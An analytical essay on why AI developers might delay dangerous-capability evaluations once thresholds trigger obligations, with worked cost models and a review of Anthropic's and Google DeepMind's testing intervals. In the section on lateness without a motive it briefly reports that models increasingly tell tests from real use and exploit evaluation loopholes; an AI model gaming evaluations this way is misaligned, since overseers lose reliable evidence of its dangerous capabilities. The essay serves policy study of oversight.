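# Incentives to delay dangerous-capability evaluations when a threshold triggers obligations

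## How a capability finding comes to trigger obligations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could seriously help with, or carry out by itself, something severely harmful, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models run these tests on their own products. Many have also published a safety framework, a policy that sets out the company's capability thresholds, how it will test for them, and what it must do once a model crosses one. The European Union and California now have rules that build on these frameworks.

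The developer that bears the burden of the obligations usually also decides when to test and when to announce the results. A late finding delays the obligations, so a company could gain from strategic delay, which means postponing a test or a decision because of the obligations that would follow. Neither a reason nor an opportunity to delay proves that a company has done so, and nobody has publicly documented a case of deliberate postponement.

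### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer commits that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are. His example is a model that could coach a malicious amateur well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may release such a model only if determined users reliably fail to get this advice from it. It may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model, or even keep it.

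Safeguards are required only once a model is found to have a dangerous capability, because they are costly and most models don't need them. This condition also lets people who disagree about whether or when the capability will arrive sign the same text. Someone who expects it next year gets a promise of safeguards by then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive has agreed to little more than some testing.

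Conditional duties appeal to lawmakers for a similar reason. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A conditional duty is one way to legislate before the evidence is in. Legislators have mostly borrowed the companies' version of it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of bills up to June 2026, found that the US state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. California's SB 53, for example, lets developers set their own standards and methods, then requires them to follow what they have written (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

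At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty have done so. As of December 2025, six had published nothing and IBM and Samsung had issued documents of a different kind, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. The number was still twelve when Zhu (2026) collected every public version for *Silent Revision*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) has the best count of what the frameworks contain. Nine of the twelve had capability thresholds (all except Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA), nine specified when or how often to test, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Several companies have revised their frameworks since, so these figures may be slightly out of date.

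### What a threshold can measure

Companies and lawmakers have placed thresholds on three different quantities, and the choice affects how early anyone can know that a model will cross.

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known lines: the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required reporting at 10^26. A developer can work this number out before training begins. Take an invented model, Heron, with 400 billion parameters and a training text of 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

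6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

Heron will exceed the European compute threshold but not the American one, and its developer knows this before training starts. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and probably a weakening one, since Bengio and colleagues report that developers now get more of their improvements from techniques applied after the initial training. Some frameworks decide when a model needs testing again by using effective compute, which adjusts the raw figure for better algorithms. That adjustment is an estimate, so it requires some judgement that a plain count avoids.

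A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. Developers can forecast this from smaller models, but nobody can establish it before the model exists. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that some capability thresholds are based on harm. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends only on the model's abilities, while Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm, so the same model can cross the first without crossing the second. The paper models expected harm as the number of attempted attacks a year, times the chance that one succeeds, times the damage per success, and then scales the result by how widely the developer releases the model. On that approach, whether a model crosses a harm threshold depends on the release plan as well as the test results.

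The pace of progress is the newest of the three candidate quantities, and it applies to AI that automates AI research. Anterola and colleagues propose choosing a measure of progress, fitting a baseline trend to past models, and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. This requires results from the new model and several older ones, and a single result above the trend may be noise. The pace of progress is likely to be the last of the three quantities to become clear.

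### One model from training to release

Suppose that Heron's developer trains it from January to April and hopes to sell access from September.

During training, the company's own managers make nearly all the decisions, with little evidence about danger. Engineers can track how well the partly trained model predicts scientific text, an early indicator mentioned in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry account of current practice. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may tell them little until they have fine-tuned the model. But risks can arise before the tests are informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, which makes a single test just before release seem late. Some companies now check earlier. Under the process in OpenAI's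 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review to move from research to staff use and another before public release.

Testing starts in May. The framework determines when to test, and the developer's evaluation team chooses the tests. The cheapest option is to compare Heron's scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe. If Heron scores higher, the team can check whether it supplies a skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence experts believe holds attackers back. The most direct and most expensive option is a simulation in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, some with Heron and some without. All of these results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out the model's best performance. A model that refuses dangerous questions will seem not to know the answers. Testers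 who remove the refusals, fine-tune for the task and supply good tools will get a higher and more realistic score. Outsiders sometimes test as well (METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol), but they need the developer's cooperation to access an unreleased model.

By June the team has results to interpret. Heron beats trained biologists on written questions. In the simulation, novices who used it got somewhat further than those who didn't, but the margin of error is wide. Karnofsky's primer explains why unclear results like these are to be expected. Most practical tests are easier than the real task, so failing them is good evidence that a model is far from the threshold, but passing them doesn't show that the model has reached it. As models improve they pass the easy tests, and the evidence becomes ambiguous at about the time the answer starts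 to matter. The usual remedy is a safety buffer, which means the company acts on a result some way short of the dangerous level. The buffer also covers progress between tests.

The determination is the formal decision that Heron has or has not crossed the threshold. In our example, senior managers make it in July. It can be hard to tell from outside who makes this decision at a real company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that final decision and veto rights were often unclear, and that independent oversight was largely absent. OpenAI writes that an internal advisory group may review its determinations and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. METR has reviewed the risk assessments of several companies, including Anthropic, but the companies still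 make the decision. Managers who cannot rule out a crossing can also apply the safeguards of the higher level without finding that the model has crossed the threshold. This is called precautionary activation. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers did this in 2025.

A determination that Heron has crossed the threshold triggers obligations. Its developer may have to add safeguards against misuse, tighten security around the weights, notify a regulator or hold the model back. Until a determination is made, a default rule applies, even if no one has written it down. Either the developer has none of these obligations yet, or it must meet all of them until it shows that the model is below the threshold. If-then commitments, read literally, have the first default, because their obligations begin only once the threshold is found to have been crossed.

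In September the company releases Heron with a report on its tests. Some developers also publish periodic risk reports, which describe their models and evidence up to a stated coverage date. The public evidence tends to be incomplete. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review in which no model report met a standard set of reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests. Anterola and colleagues add that companies often rely on proprietary tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

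### Five ways to move the date

Heron's developer could push its obligations past September in any of these ways:

1. Test later. The company runs the simulation in October, after staff and early customers have been using Heron for months.
2. Test on time and decide later. The results arrive in June, and managers ask for another trial, then another review. METR's nine common elements of frameworks include the timing of tests, but not a deadline for the determination.
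3. Test an early checkpoint, or elicit weakly. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. The company tests the March checkpoint, or leaves the refusals switched on, and records a low score. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's count included an intention to elicit full capabilities.
4. Argue that the event requiring a test has not occurred. Amazon promises to re-test a released model before major updates that could "meaningfully enhance" its abilities, and Naver tests early if performance has risen sixfold. Someone has to decide what counts as meaningful, or how to measure six times.
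5. Rewrite the threshold before it applies. If the company raises the line in May, Heron may never cross it.

Outsiders can detect a late test from its date, and they can detect a slow decision if the company also publishes when the results came in. Weak elicitation is harder to detect because the record will show a test done on schedule with a reassuring result.

Rewriting is the easiest to study because the texts are public. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments across successive versions of the frameworks and found that 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Numbers were repeatedly dropped from threshold clauses. For instance, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI-driven research originally gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but was changed to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". Language models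 did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, though other models found the same overall direction when they recoded a sample. The figures show that companies can loosen thresholds and that commitments often do get looser. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the figures don't establish that any company loosened a threshold because a model was about to cross it.

### Lateness without a motive

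Every delay on that list could also happen at a company that badly wanted to know the answer.

Dangerous-capability tests are immature. Karnofsky called the field very young in 2024, and testing has since become harder in at least one respect. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A team that distrusts its own result has a good reason to run the test again. Waiting can also improve the evidence, since an early checkpoint may be too unfinished to give informative results. Trials with human participants take a long time even if the company tries to speed them up.

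Evaluation results can be ambiguous because the threshold itself is vague. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that companies often fail to specify whether they assume a novice or an expert attacker, and that many compare a new model with existing AI systems when the better baseline would be no AI. Two honest analysts could disagree for weeks about whether Heron's June results meet such a threshold. A company that then rewrites the threshold may be fixing a real defect, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening without a change log and stated reasons.

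Staff shortages are the hardest cause to classify. Good elicitation takes experienced researchers with enough time, and the same people may have several models to test. Heron's evaluators may simply be overworked in May, but managers decided months earlier how many of them to hire, and a company that stands to lose from an early finding has less reason to hire more. Bengio and colleagues cite the argument that developers' incentives are poorly aligned with thorough risk assessment. Such incentives could make tests late through understaffing, without anyone choosing to delay them.

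## When postponing a test pays: a worked model

A developer's incentive to delay a test depends partly on what the obligations cost and partly on the default rule that applies until somebody tests. In a small calculation, delay is profitable under one default and expensive under the other.

Let p be the probability that Heron exceeds the threshold. If a test finds that it does, the developer must meet obligations that cost c a week. If Heron exceeds the threshold and has no safeguards, the developer itself loses an average of h a week, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Its managers can test now or wait d weeks while staff and early customers keep using Heron. Assume for now that the test is free, instant and always right, and that safeguards remove all the harm.

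All the dollar figures and probabilities for Heron are invented. In this example, p is 0.3, c is $10 million, h is $4 million and d is 8.

### Two default rules

If the developer tests now, it pays for the obligations only if Heron exceeds the threshold. The expected cost over eight weeks is 0.3 × $10 million × 8, or $24 million.

Suppose first that untested models carry no obligation. A developer that waits pays nothing for safeguards during the eight weeks, and runs a 30% chance of losing $4 million a week. Its expected cost is $9.6 million, so the delay gains it:

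p(c − h)d = 0.3 × ($10m − $4m) × 8 = $14.4 million

Now suppose that untested models carry the full obligation. A developer that waits pays $10 million every week, dangerous model or not, when a test would have had a 70% chance of freeing it. The delay loses it:

(1 − p)cd = 0.7 × $10m × 8 = $56 million

| Default while untested | Cost if tested now | Cost if tested in 8 weeks | Effect of delay |
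|---|---|---|---|
| No obligation | $24m | $9.6m | gains $14.4m |
| Full obligation | $24m | $80m | loses $56m |

Under the no-obligation default, the developer gains from delay whenever c is larger than h, which will often be true because most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If an unprotected Heron did $50 million of total harm a week, including harm to the developer, an eight-week delay would cost society 0.3 × ($50m − $10m) × 8, or $96 million, while the developer would still gain $14.4 million.

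The gain also grows with p, here the developer's own estimate. A developer that thinks Heron is almost certainly harmless (p = 0.05) gains only $2.4 million by waiting, while one at p = 0.9 gains $43.2 million. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to delay testing the models that most need it. Under the full-obligation default, a developer never gains by waiting, but at p = 0.9 it loses only $8 million because it expects to owe the obligations anyway.

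A fine can offset the gain from delay. If a regulator catches half of all delays, the fine must exceed $14.4 million ÷ 0.5, or $28.8 million. If it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed $144 million. If the law allows a fine only when the late test shows that the model had crossed the threshold, the developer pays in 30% of the cases the regulator catches, so at a 50% detection rate the fine must exceed $96 million. Whether real fines are that large depends on the statute. Detection is probably the harder part, because a test can be late whether the team was overworked or delayed it deliberately. A regulator could fine every missed date regardless of the reason, which is much easier to enforce but also punishes honest teams.

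### Quick tests and harmless models

The full-obligation default looks much better so far, but mainly because the calculation assumed an instant and perfect test. Suppose instead that a thorough test of Heron takes six weeks, and a quick one takes one week but misses half of all real crossings. The full obligation applies until a result comes in.

With the thorough test, the developer pays $60 million during the six weeks and then has a 30% chance of owing $10 million a week for the remaining two, for an expected total of $66 million. With the quick test, it pays $10 million in the first week. The 15% chance that the test has found a crossing adds an expected $10.5 million over the next seven weeks, and the 15% chance that it has missed one adds only $4.2 million to the developer's expected cost. The expected total is $24.7 million.

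The quick test therefore saves $41.3 million. Most of this saving is harmless in itself, because an accurate one-week test would save $35 million. The other $6.3 million comes from missing real crossings, and it grows by $0.9 million a week until somebody tests again. Postponing a test only delays the result, but a developer that has recorded a pass on a weak test may have no reason to test again.

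Testers can weaken a test without falsifying anything by putting little effort into elicitation. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think developers may be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation when the worry is human misuse, because developers can give evaluators kinds of access that ordinary users lack. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently justify the claim when the worry is a system acting on its own. They would require developers to list and defend such assumptions, and would halt development if the defence is inadequate. In the terms used here, a weak test would leave the full obligation in place.

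Economists studying certification have found something similar among ordinary sellers. According to *Test Design*, when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. An AI developer is in much the same position if it picks its own test and needs only a result of "below the threshold".

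Developers of harmless models also bear a cost. In the example, Heron has a 70% chance of being below the threshold, in which case the developer has spent $60 million on unnecessary safeguards during the thorough test. Small companies might be unable to afford this. METR's policy director said in a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), that some companies reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person had told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean halting the firm's research and moving the whole team onto security. A company like that would have to do so for every new model until the test results came back, even if none of the models proved dangerous.

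### Sellers who would rather not know

Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI developers wrote safety frameworks. A manufacturer can usually test its product more easily than its customers can, so lawmakers have often required it to disclose what it finds. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they called paradoxical.

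Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the field, describe what economists call unravelling. The seller with the best product publishes its quality to stand out. The second-best seller then has the same reason to publish, and so on, until buyers take silence as a sign of the worst quality. If everyone knows that a seller can test for free, buyers won't accept "we haven't tested" as an excuse, so the seller tests and publishes. A duty to disclose makes the excuse believable. Buyers assume that a silent seller has no results, since it would have had to publish them, and treat its product as average. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

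Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, worked out how far this effect goes when tests cost money. In their analysis, each firm sells a different product and doesn't know its risk, but can pay for a test that reveals the risk exactly. Buyers bear the harm themselves, so they pay less for a product they believe to be dangerous.

In an example in their appendix, nine buyers in ten value the product at 5 and the tenth values it at 7. The expected harm is 4 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, and production is free. If the firm hasn't tested, buyers expect harm of 4.4, so it charges 0.6, sells to everyone and earns 0.6 per buyer. If it tests and must disclose the result, it can charge everyone 1 when the expected harm is 4. When the expected harm is 6, only the tenth buyer will pay 1, so the firm earns 0.1 per buyer. With testing,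 it earns an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 per buyer, so the test is worth 0.22 per buyer to the firm.

Now suppose the firm can keep a bad result private. Buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has tested, so a firm with a bad result can pass for an untested one and earn up to 0.6. The test is now worth at least 0.32, and more once buyers grow wary of silence, because that lowers what an untested firm can earn. A firm whose test costs 0.25 would run it if disclosure were voluntary and skip it if disclosure were compulsory.

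Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either regime can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure stops firms from hiding bad news, but it also means fewer firms gather information. They couldn't find a simple condition that separates the two cases. Related papers reach different answers under different assumptions. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who may keep quiet spend too much on information, which favours compulsory disclosure for sellers. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* reports that compulsory disclosure gives the best outcome if seller and buyer start out equally informed, but not if the owner already knows more before investigating.

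In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, a duty to disclose makes a test less valuable but never worthless, so a firm would still accept a free one. Heron's developer would turn down a free test under the no-obligation default, because an early result costs it $14.4 million. The difference arises because buyers treat an untested product as one of average risk, while the no-obligation default treats an untested model as harmless. A fairly small interim obligation, costing $1.8 million a week ($14.4m ÷ 8), would cancel the developer's gain from waiting, even if it did nothing to reduce the harm.

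### Which assumptions fail for AI developers

The biggest difference is that buyers in these analyses suffer the harm themselves, so they punish a seller they distrust. Someone who pays for Heron to write software isn't much more likely than anyone else to die in an attack planned with it, and may even prefer a more capable model. The market penalty for an untested model is therefore likely to be weak. Who is at risk also affects how much a test is worth to society. In the appendix example it is worth only 0.18, less than it is worth to the firm, because the only people at risk can decline to buy.

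Liability could restore the penalty. Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm however careful it was, compulsory and voluntary disclosure work equally well, and the firm always has some reason to learn its risks because it will pay for any harm. In the Heron example, strict liability for the full $50 million a week would raise h from $4 million to $50 million, and an eight-week delay would then lose the developer $96 million. Negligence liability has no such effect in their analysis, because a firm that took proper care pays nothing. Even strict liability has a limit, since a company can't pay more than it owns, and the harms that AI thresholds are meant to prevent could far exceed that.

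The firms in these papers also start out with no private information about their products, whereas an AI developer has results from smaller models and early checkpoints, and its staff use the new model every day. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms had such information, buyers would take a decision not to test as a bad sign. A regulator could draw the same inference about an AI company that puts off a test, but would have trouble telling whether the company expected a bad result or was just busy.

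Enforcement is another weak point, because the state can enforce a duty to disclose only if it can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has the information. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can, through subpoenas and compelled testimony. With AI it isn't always clear what counts as having the information. An engineer who has watched Heron troubleshoot a laboratory procedure has learned something about whether it crosses the threshold without running any test.

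They also assume that a test reveals the risk exactly, and that the firm can prove the result to others, perhaps by having a reputable outsider attest to it. Barnett and Thiergart's point about elicitation undermines the first assumption. Dranove and Jin review several reasons to be careful about the second. Some smog-check inspectors pass failing cars because a reputation for easy passes brings in business. Sellers who can shop around among certifiers and publish only the most favourable rating will produce a biased record even if each certifier is honest. A developer that commissioned three outside tests of Heron and released only the most reassuring one would bias the record in the same way.

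Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should also require disclosure, which would solve the problem. The real testing rules they cite fall short of that control. US regulations required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but not to check whether the smoke was toxic.

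None of these papers models timing. In each, a firm chooses only whether to test, but an AI developer usually has to decide when to test.

### Reasons to find out early

So far, the only benefit of testing early has been avoiding h. But safeguards take time to build, and a developer that learns early that its system has crossed the threshold can build them while the rest of the company finishes the product.

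Suppose that Heron's safeguards take twelve weeks to build, that it can't go on sale without them if it exceeds the threshold, and that each week of missed sales costs $15 million. If the developer tests twelve weeks before launch, the September date holds whatever the result. If it tests eight weeks later and finds a crossing, the launch slips by eight weeks. The expected loss is 0.3 × $15m × 8, or $36 million, which exceeds the $14.4 million gained by waiting. In general, the delay pays only if a week of missed sales costs less than c − h, here $6 million. A successful model might well earn more than that a week.

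Painter has seen companies respond to this kind of pressure. His team at METR advises developers on their safety frameworks, and he said that writing one leads companies to hire and spend on security and safeguards in ways he doesn't think they otherwise would. Executives who might have seen safety work as pleasant but unrelated to the product realise that it could become the "rate-limiting step" on more advanced models. Painter is well placed to see this, but he gave no hiring figures, and he was describing the effect of having a commitment at all, not of testing early. A company could also prepare its safeguards in advance and still put off the finding.

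This counter-incentive also requires that a crossing would delay the launch. If the developer can launch first and test afterwards, no sales are at risk and the $14.4 million incentive to postpone returns. The same is true if managers expect to waive the rule. Painter thought it quite likely that developers will feel pressure to break their own limits because a competitor has done so. The proposal that METR originally worked on contained an escape clause for a similar situation. A developer that believed the risk from AI was already intolerably high, and that stopping would make things worse, could continue if it notified the authorities and called for state intervention. A manager who expects to use such a clause has less reason to fear discovering a crossing late.

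### Competing developers

Competition makes an early finding more damaging to a developer, because customers can leave for a rival that hasn't tested yet. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) argue that the advantage of releasing first pushes developers to keep testing short, and that developers can end up treating their guess at a rival's release date as a deadline. They cite theoretical work on technology races in which developers gradually cut their investment in safety to some low level.

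The Heron example can show how this changes a developer's decision. Raise h to $12 million a week, so that a developer with no competitors would test on time (a delay would lose it $4.8 million). Then add a rival with a similar model, and assume that either both models exceed the threshold or neither does. If only one company is under the obligations, it loses customers worth $5 million a week to the other. These are the expected costs to Heron's developer over eight weeks:

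| | Rival tests on time | Rival delays |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer tests on time | $24m | $36m |
| Heron's developer delays | $16.8m | $28.8m |

Heron's developer saves $7.2 million by delaying, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same costs, so both delay and each pays $28.8 million, although each would have paid only $24 million if both had tested on time. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company needs to be reckless for this to happen, and each would be better off under a rule that required both to test on time.

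The full-obligation default would remove the reward for waiting, but competition would then threaten the quality of the test, because the first company to clear its model could start selling without the cost of safeguards. Bova and colleagues also mention that developers compete over how safe their systems appear, which can lead them to favour tests for risks that shrink as models improve.

### Lateness that nobody chose

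The calculations above treat delay as a decision, but Bova and colleagues devote the main part of their paper to a formal model of dangerous-capability testing in which findings come late because the tests are weak or underfunded.

They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and arrange the tests along it by severity. Each stretch of the scale has a detection rate, which measures how readily the tests there reveal a danger that the AI system really has. The estimate of the system's danger is the highest level that any test has revealed. They rule out false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the detection rate is a constant r and the system has passed the threshold by an amount x, the chance that testers have noticed is:

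1 − e^(−rx)

The chance of detection starts at zero and rises as the system moves further past the threshold, so some lag is normal even with decent tests. In the paper's first illustration, the threshold is at 5 and danger rises by one point per time step. One testing programme has four times the detection rate of the other. It detects the crossing after half a step on average, while the weaker programme takes one and a half steps and has a little under a 10% chance of never detecting it. If a step lasted eight weeks, the weaker programme would detect the crossing eight weeks later than the stronger one, the same delay Heron's managers were considering.

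The results get much worse when tests for severe dangers are scarce. Bova and colleagues cut the detection rate above level 6 to 0.1, to represent evaluators who have run out of money to design harder tests. The stronger programme then misses the threshold crossing about 10% of the time, and the weaker one about 40%. If the threshold is above the level where tests become scarce, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. A company that raised its threshold without building harder tests would be in this position and could keep testing on schedule without finding anything.

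They also simulate how competition affects a testing budget. Spending on new tests starts high and falls quickly as commercial pressure grows. For a while the early tests keep the estimates accurate, and may even make them more accurate. Then the systems outgrow the tests, and just past the threshold the estimate falls far behind and the chance of detecting the crossing becomes very low. The good early record adds to the danger because people may believe they understand the risks well. The paper also lists motivated reasoning as a barrier to effective testing. Staff working to a tight deadline dismiss the first warnings as false positives and put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, so the company treats the system as safe even though the test detected the crossing promptly.

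All of these numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and concluded that it was too hard to infer real detection rates from them, so their model can't estimate the lag at any actual company. It does support splitting a fixed budget between the dangers just ahead of current systems and the more severe ones further off. Evaluators who watch only the near dangers fall steadily further behind, and those who watch only a distant threshold may not see that systems are approaching it. A developer that puts off building good tests has to spend more in less time to get even a moderate chance of detection. It also has less data on how fast the danger is rising, so it is more likely to aim the new tests at the wrong level.

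## Testing at fixed intervals: Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2025

A developer that commits to testing dates in advance can't postpone a test without missing a date. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both began with such schedules. Each planned to test again whenever its models' effective compute had grown by a set amount. Each also planned to test after a set number of months, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without a new training run. By February 2025, Anthropic had doubled its time interval and Google DeepMind had stopped giving figures.

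Anthropic (2023) set the tighter schedule in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months. The tests looked for signs that a model was approaching the next "AI Safety Level", a capability tier that required stronger security and protection against misuse. If a test found such signs before the security for the next level was ready, Anthropic would pause training while it assessed how dangerous the model was. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and senior staff would discuss deleting them.

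The pause gave managers a reason to decide quickly, since asking for another trial would have kept training at a standstill.

Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, announced in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). Under the framework, the company was "aiming" to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and planned "early warning" tests that a model would pass some way before reaching one. If a model passed them before the right safeguards were ready, Google would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as writing more precise early-warning tests.

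Google DeepMind said it was "aiming" to follow the sixfold schedule, which is a weaker commitment than saying it "will". It expected to have the framework in operation only by early 2025 and published a replacement that February, so the schedule may never have applied to a full round of testing.

### What a fourfold interval permits

Effective compute counts better techniques as well as extra operations, so a developer that doubles the number of operations and makes its methods twice as efficient raises its effective compute fourfold.

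Training Heron took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Suppose its developer has adopted Anthropic's 2023 schedule and Heron has scored just below the level that triggers a response. The developer can train a successor with the equivalent of 1.44 × 10^26 operations (4 × 3.6 × 10^25) before the compute rule requires another test.

The safety buffer covers this gap. Anthropic aimed to make its tests trigger while a model was still a factor of six short of the capability it was worried about, which for Heron would put the dangerous level at about 2.16 × 10^26. When the compute rule calls for that test, the successor is still short of the dangerous level by a factor of:

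6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

How much time this leaves depends on the pace of progress. The second major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), has a rough estimate for 2018 to 2024. Training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements after training another 3, which multiply to about 35. At that rate:

- a fourfold increase takes ln 4 ÷ ln 35 = 0.39 years, or about 20 weeks
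- a further 1.5-fold increase takes ln 1.5 ÷ ln 35 = 0.11 years, or about 6 weeks

If only the compute rule applied, the developer could go about 20 weeks between tests and then have about six weeks to finish testing before its models reached the dangerous level. The three-month rule would require a test after about 13 weeks and leave about 13 weeks to finish testing. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

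Google DeepMind left a smaller margin. It wanted tests that a model would be sure to pass before coming within a factor of six, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. The interval between tests was also a factor of six, so the guaranteed margin was 6 ÷ 6 = 1, and in the worst case a model could reach the critical level just as the next round of tests began. The real margin was larger if Google's tests were more sensitive than this minimum.

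These margins are less reliable than the arithmetic suggests. Anthropic described how to measure effective compute as an open research question. Dangerous skills may also develop unevenly. If novices fail at a laboratory procedure because they lack one piece of advice, a model that learns to supply it could cross the threshold well before effective compute has grown fourfold. Anthropic's single buffer also had to cover the growth between tests, allow for the time that testing takes, and compensate for the low scores of partly trained models, which haven't yet had the fine-tuning that brings out their abilities.

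### Three days late

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance for the first time in 2024 and published the results that October, together with the new version of the policy. The announcement, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), mentions a set of evaluations that staff completed three days late. Anthropic (2026) keeps the full list on its policy page, and it has four items:

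- The latest evaluations finished three days after the three-month interval had ended.
- Staff replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy named in the policy with others they considered better. On one reading of an ambiguous clause, they should have updated the policy as well.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or taking the best of several attempts.
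- Staff had not designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of a buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. It said that it had used the three days to improve the evaluations, and that the results still showed that its models were sufficiently far from the thresholds.

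The lateness was trivial, since effective compute growing 35-fold a year rises only about 3% in three days. There was also very little to gain, since a developer with Heron's invented costs and a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold would save about $130,000 by waiting three days. Anthropic itself reported the miss, and nothing in the episode suggests strategic delay.

The weak elicitation deserves more attention, because outsiders couldn't have detected it by checking a date. Anthropic based its assurance that its models were far from the thresholds on the same testing programme that had left out standard techniques. The assurance could still be sound if the distance was large, since a model that fails badly may still fail with better prompting. But the buffer was meant to absorb this kind of error, and in one domain Anthropic hadn't established that it had a buffer. Readers had to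 trust the company's judgement of how far away the thresholds were.

### Six months instead of three

Anthropic's main remedy was to lengthen the interval. Under the 2024 policy, staff would first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model would meet that standard after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how test results might change. It explained that a three-month cycle had pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones, and that the science wasn't mature enough to determine exactly how large a buffer should be.

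The first reason is a real trade-off, and a calculation shows when it favours the longer interval. The calculation assumes that a model crosses a threshold at a random moment between tests, and that each test on a given schedule has the same chance of detecting this. If each quarterly test has a 50% chance, the crossing is detected after 4.5 months on average. The first test comes after an average of 1.5 months, and missed detections add an average of 3 more. Tests every six months match this only if each has an 80% chance of detecting the crossing. If each quarterly test has more than a two-thirds chance, even perfect tests every six months would take longer on average.

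This somewhat understates the case for better tests, because a test that misses a skill in March may well miss it again in June. Real detection rates would settle the question, but Bova and colleagues found them too hard to infer from published evaluations. Anthropic's reason is therefore plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

The longer interval also lets models advance further. Anthropic's 2024 measure of effective compute concerns a model before fine-tuning, so later improvements come on top of it. By Anthropic's estimate these triple effective compute in a year, which makes a factor of 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. A model that stayed just short of both triggers could therefore improve by:

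- 4 × 1.3, or about 5.3-fold, with a three-month limit
- 4 × 1.7, or about 6.9-fold, with a six-month limit

The old sixfold buffer would have covered the first figure but not the second. That difference is tentative because the estimate for improvements after training is informal, but Anthropic lengthened the interval and dropped the numerical buffer in the same revision.

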